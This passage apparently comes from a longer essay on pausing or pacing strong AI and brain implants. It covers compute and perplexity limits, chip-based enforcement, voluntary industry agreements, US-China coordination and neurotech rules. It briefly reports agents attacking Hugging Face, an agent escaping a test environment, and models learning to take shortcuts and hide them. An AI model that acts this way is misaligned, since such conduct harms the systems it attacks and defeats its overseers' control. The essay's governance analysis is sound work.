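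The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy in essays and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that strong AI will come from thousands of small steps, each useful and harmless in itself, so stopping them all would take a worldwide totalitarian government. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

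In practice the two men agreed more than this suggests. In October 2005 they jointly wrote an article in The New York Times condemning the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as the design of a weapon.

Kurzweil's argument about small steps was strong when thousands of researchers were working on AI with ordinary computers. It is weaker now that the most capable models come from a few companies with enormous data centres, because those companies are much easier to find and regulate.

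### Technologies that people held back

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 for the laboratories it funded, and relaxed them over the next few years as the danger began to seem smaller.

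Scientists mostly kept to the moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the rules that followed, but in 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The team then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved piece. The delay did little damage to the field, and by 1978 researchers had bacteria that made human insulin.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. Scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology probably doesn't make human cloning impossible, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The rules on altering human embryos have held less well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A court later sentenced him to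 three years in prison, and his announcement did not start a race to produce more gene-edited babies.

Mirror life is the closest parallel to unpredictable posthuman minds, because scientists want to give it up before anyone can make it. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would be safe. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, so it is too early to know whether researchers will follow this advice.

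These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can, but they don't disprove Vinge's argument, which is about technologies that give their owners a large advantage. Cloned babies and mirror bacteria would give a country almost no advantage. Recombinant DNA was extremely valuable, and scientists held it back only briefly before going ahead under rules. The precedents therefore suggest that a short pause or slower development of strong AI is more achievable than a permanent ban.

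### From a six-month pause to a limit on computing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched his own AI company the same year.

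The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, later described how a longer halt could work. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent superintelligence and fully autonomous general AI while people keep building more limited tools. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes to do this mainly through hardware, because software is easy to copy and carry across borders, while the chips that train large models are scarce, expensive and very hard to make.

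Under this plan, governments would set two hard limits, which could be adjusted later. No AI output could depend on more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. If one chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the first limit in about four months. A group with 1,000 such chips would need more than thirty years, so inspectors could ignore it.

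The chips would help with enforcement. A modern phone can block software that its maker has not approved, and AI chips could have similar security features. They could report their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working when a licence expired. Aguirre expects that checking compliance would need only a handful of large companies to cooperate, and that they would not have to hand over their models or data. This partly answers Hodak's fear that a ban on AI training would require a surveillance state.

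The answer weakens with time, as Aguirre himself accepts. As chips improve, smaller and smaller groups of them will reach the limits, and eventually perhaps single chips will. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing power. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level in three years to remain equally strict. A computing limit might delay development by a decade, but probably not by a century.

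Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most AI laws assumed models become more capable through more pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Pretraining still seems to bring steady improvement, according to figures published by both OpenAI and Anthropic, although Caputo saw signs that it was reaching its limits. But a law that counts only the computing used in training can miss gains from other methods. Aguirre's limit on speed covers part of this gap, because it also restricts finished models.

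Aguirre would add strict liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Their developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, so ordinary rules would still apply to it. Strict liability would push companies towards safer designs without anyone having to define superintelligence. It would do little to prevent a disaster that nobody survives, because companies would not expect to be sued afterwards. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for large-scale risks and wants a licensing system to follow, in which developers of the most powerful systems would have to show that they are safe before building them.

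In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, which suggests that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. The two conditions make the prohibition more like an open-ended pause than relinquishment. But the statement gives no way to tell when a system has become superintelligent, and scientists may never agree on whether something nobody has built is safe.

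### What people inside the companies want

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to pace automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down but not for a slowdown itself, so people who disagree about when to use those means can still sign. The signatories include Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

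By September Amodei wanted to start slowing AI development. He gives two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

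His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

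Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that the models of the time could teach researchers little. That objection is fair if the aim was alignment research. But the 2023 letter also called for new regulators and an audit system, which take years to set up however weak the models are. In July 2026, Amodei signed a statement acknowledging that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development, so three years of work on them would have been useful.

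In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He now wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

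### Perplexity as a limit

Any speed limit needs a way to measure speed. Altman and Brockman, who in November called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, suggest using perplexity. This is another way of expressing a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. If the loss is L bits per word, then

perplexity = 2^L

A model with a loss of 2 bits has a perplexity of 4, which means its uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

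Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure. A company that trains more efficiently can build a better model within a computing limit, but the improvement will usually show up in the model's perplexity. However, perplexity figures are commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI published its figures even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures.

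But Kaplan also thinks perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures only what the model learned in pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit set at GPT-4o's perplexity would have allowed all of that improvement.

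Such a limit might even make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve their pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to take shortcuts and hide them. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the time to find better ways to train models. A company might also be able to game the measure, for instance by leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data so that its model did badly on the test but remained very capable at everything else.

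In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If this applies to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and two years' worth of improvement would take nearly four. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and companies that could improve their models only after pretraining would probably find faster ways to do so.

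Halving the speed would be a great success for pacing, but it would not achieve the ceiling Altman and Brockman want on how far AI can exceed people, because models could keep improving below the ceiling's perplexity limit. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside perplexity. Lorica wants to follow two of these in 2027, the share of AI development done by AI and people's ability to monitor it, and they seem closer to the actual danger.

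The proposal has larger gaps than those involving perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it gives no first limit, no inspector, and no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, to its real competitive disadvantage, after an agent escaped from a test environment. That pause is evidence against the strongest form of Vinge's claim, but the company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

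### Who would enforce the limits

Enforcement in the United States is so far mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

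In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that companies can't police themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed in fraud.

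Pay is one reason Karpf doubts that evaluators would be independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to annoy a future employer. If evaluators are paid as much as employees, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

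Karpf objects to who would control the slowdown rather than to slowing down, and he agrees that an unregulated race is the worst arrangement. In a later essay, Amodei partly answers him by calling for legislation. A law could give evaluators real authority and punish companies for obstructing them, but it would not remove the difference in pay. Regulators might have to bar evaluators from joining the companies for several years after leaving their posts, and pay them enough to accept that condition.

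Legislation would also solve a problem with antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept safety as an excuse. AI companies that agreed to delay better products could face a similar ruling. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

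Pachocki's proposal might reduce the legal risk, because each company would adopt the limits individually. But if each promised to stop only as long as the others did, a court might still treat those promises as an agreement. Companies would not face this risk if a law imposed the same limits on all of them.

### The United States and China

A law that binds only American companies would not solve Vinge's problem, because China also has capable AI developers. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues for the restrictions in an essay that describes two scenarios for 2028. It says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that they should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. A country with a large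 lead can also slow down for a while without losing it.

Others think this approach makes cooperation harder. The Decoder described an earlier essay by Amodei as Cold War logic. The Toda Peace Institute replies that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, the rules must apply beyond a coalition of democracies. It wants the United Nations to start working on verification before the next big jump in AI capability, drawing on decades of arms control between countries that did not trust each other. It also wants an international body with the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy than a group of American allies, but UN negotiations usually take years, and Amodei is worried about the next six to twelve months.

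Some Chinese officials and scientists take the danger seriously. In March 2024 a group that included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is very close to the speed limit Amodei proposes. Yao also signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

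The Chinese government objects mainly that some countries would be left behind. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese officials have long described American chip restrictions as an attempt to contain their country. To them, a plan that combines those restrictions with a common limit on the pace of AI development could look like a way to keep China permanently in second place.

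Verification through chips has the same difficulty. A few days after Li's speech, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China contained ways to track them or shut them down remotely. Nvidia said they did not. Aguirre wants to use these same features, and a government that fears them as foreign weapons is unlikely to accept them unless it shares control. China is also developing its own chips, which a scheme run by American suppliers would not cover.

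An agreement is still possible. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while they were enemies, partly because each could count the other's launchers from space. Large data centres are also visible from above and use a great deal of electricity, so a limit on very large training runs may be the easiest to check. A limit on how companies use reinforcement learning, or on how much of their research is done by AI, would need inspectors inside the buildings.

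### Implants already need permission

In most countries, a company needs regulators' permission to put an experimental brain-machine interface in a person's brain, but not to train an AI model. In 2022 the FDA turned down Neuralink's first request to begin human trials. According to Reuters, the agency was worried about the device's battery, the chance that the implant's wires would move to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the implant without damaging tissue. Neuralink got permission the following year. To sell the device, it will have to show reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective for a stated use.

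Implant developers already bear the burden of proof that supporters of strong precaution want to place on AI developers. But the FDA weighs risks and benefits for patients, not whether an implant might lead to posthumans. If a memory implant proved very safe and effective, the approval system alone would give regulators little reason to refuse it over its possible effects on society.

Rules that address effects beyond the patient are newer and mostly concern privacy. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing, and warns against employers using the technology to monitor workers. It also calls for explicit consent and strong protection of brain data. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect will depend on national laws.

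Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data one of its headsets had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California have extended their privacy laws to neural data. These laws may prevent serious abuses, but they would hardly slow the development of a device that made people smarter.

China comes closest to a rule on enhancement itself. Its 2024 ethical guidelines prioritize interfaces that restore lost functions and allow work on enhancement, such as improving attention or memory, only under strict supervision and where there is a clear benefit. But the government is also promoting the industry, and in 2025 it set a goal of major technical breakthroughs by 2027, so competition between countries could create pressure to loosen these rules too.

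### Treatment and enhancement

A rule that allows treatment and restricts enhancement needs a way to tell them apart. A common approach is to call a device treatment if it brings someone up to normal human function and enhancement if it goes further. This works for an implant that lets a paralysed person speak, but less well for memory, which declines with age in almost everyone. A device that gave a healthy 75-year-old the memory they had at 30 would restore something they had lost, but would also put them far above what is normal at 75.

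The same device can also go from treatment to enhancement without new surgery. Neuralink's best cursor control is already about as fast as a healthy person's with a mouse. If a software update doubled that speed, a patient who received the implant as a treatment would have an enhanced ability, and it would be cruel to slow the device back down to normal.

Approving a device for one use can also lead to others. American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, although the company can't advertise those uses. A wealthy person who wanted an implant for enhancement might find a willing surgeon at home or abroad. In 2014 the neurologist Philip Kennedy, who hopes implants will keep people ahead of intelligent machines, travelled to Belize and paid to have electrodes put in his own healthy brain. He wanted to record his speech signals, and he had been unable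 to continue such research on patients in the United States. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed most of the hardware.

Regulators may be able to limit enhancement without drawing a perfect line between it and treatment. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, a risk that someone who can't speak may reasonably accept but a healthy person usually shouldn't. If regulators compare risks and benefits for each group of users, most enhancement will fail the test for now. This limit will disappear if the surgery becomes very safe, or if devices such as inhaled particles make it unnecessary.

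There seems to be no campaign for a general moratorium on brain enhancement like those for AI. The Morningside Group wanted international and national guidelines to limit which enhancements people may use and where, but it warned that outright bans could push the technology underground, much as Kurzweil had argued. Scientists have asked for moratoria on changing human beings when they thought the danger was near. In 2019, after He Jiankui's experiment, a group of prominent researchers called for one on editing genes that children inherit. Scientists may not yet see the danger from brain enhancement as near because no device makes a healthy person more intelligent, and approval to sell one would take years.

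### What inspectors could see

Whether rules can work depends partly on how easily people can break them in secret. The table compares the two technologies.

| | Strong AI | Brain-machine interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before the first test | Usually none | Required for human trials in most countries |
| Easiest thing to detect | Large data centres and orders for chips | Surgery, and an implant that shows up on a scan |
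| Hardest thing to detect | Better algorithms and new training methods | Gradual changes in what users want |
| Speed of spread | Millions of copies within days | One operation at a time |
| Reversing a mistake | Impossible once others have copied the model | Often possible, by switching off or removing the device |

Inspectors can observe AI equipment much more easily than how companies use it. The same data centre can run a chatbot, search for new medicines, or train a system that improves itself. Once a company has published a model, inspectors can do little about the copies.

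A government might give a few soldiers enhancing implants without anyone noticing, but thousands of people with remarkable new abilities would attract attention. In 2018, the American military research agency DARPA started a programme to develop interfaces for able-bodied service members that work without surgery. These would be harder to monitor than implants, since a soldier could take one off before an inspection. Even so, trying to produce superhuman minds this way would probably take many years and involve many visible failures, which would give other countries time to respond.

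### What the public wants

In polls, most Americans favour slowing AI. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists have proved it safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and few people will object to the word "safe", so these figures may overstate support for an actual ban.

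A Gallup survey from the same year is more useful because its question included a trade-off. In it, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Still, "more slowly" is vague. Neither survey asked whether people would accept a two-year delay in new cancer treatments or a Chinese lead in AI, and either prospect might reduce support.

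Opinion on brain implants depends strongly on their purpose. In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2021, 56% of Americans thought that widespread use of computer chips in the brain to process information faster and more accurately would be bad for society, and only 13% thought it would be good. But 77% favoured using such implants to help paralysed people move, and 64% to treat age-related mental decline. The latter use falls between treatment and enhancement, so the public may be readier than some ethicists to count it as medicine. Opinions may have changed since the survey, which took place more than two years before Neuralink's first patient received an implant.
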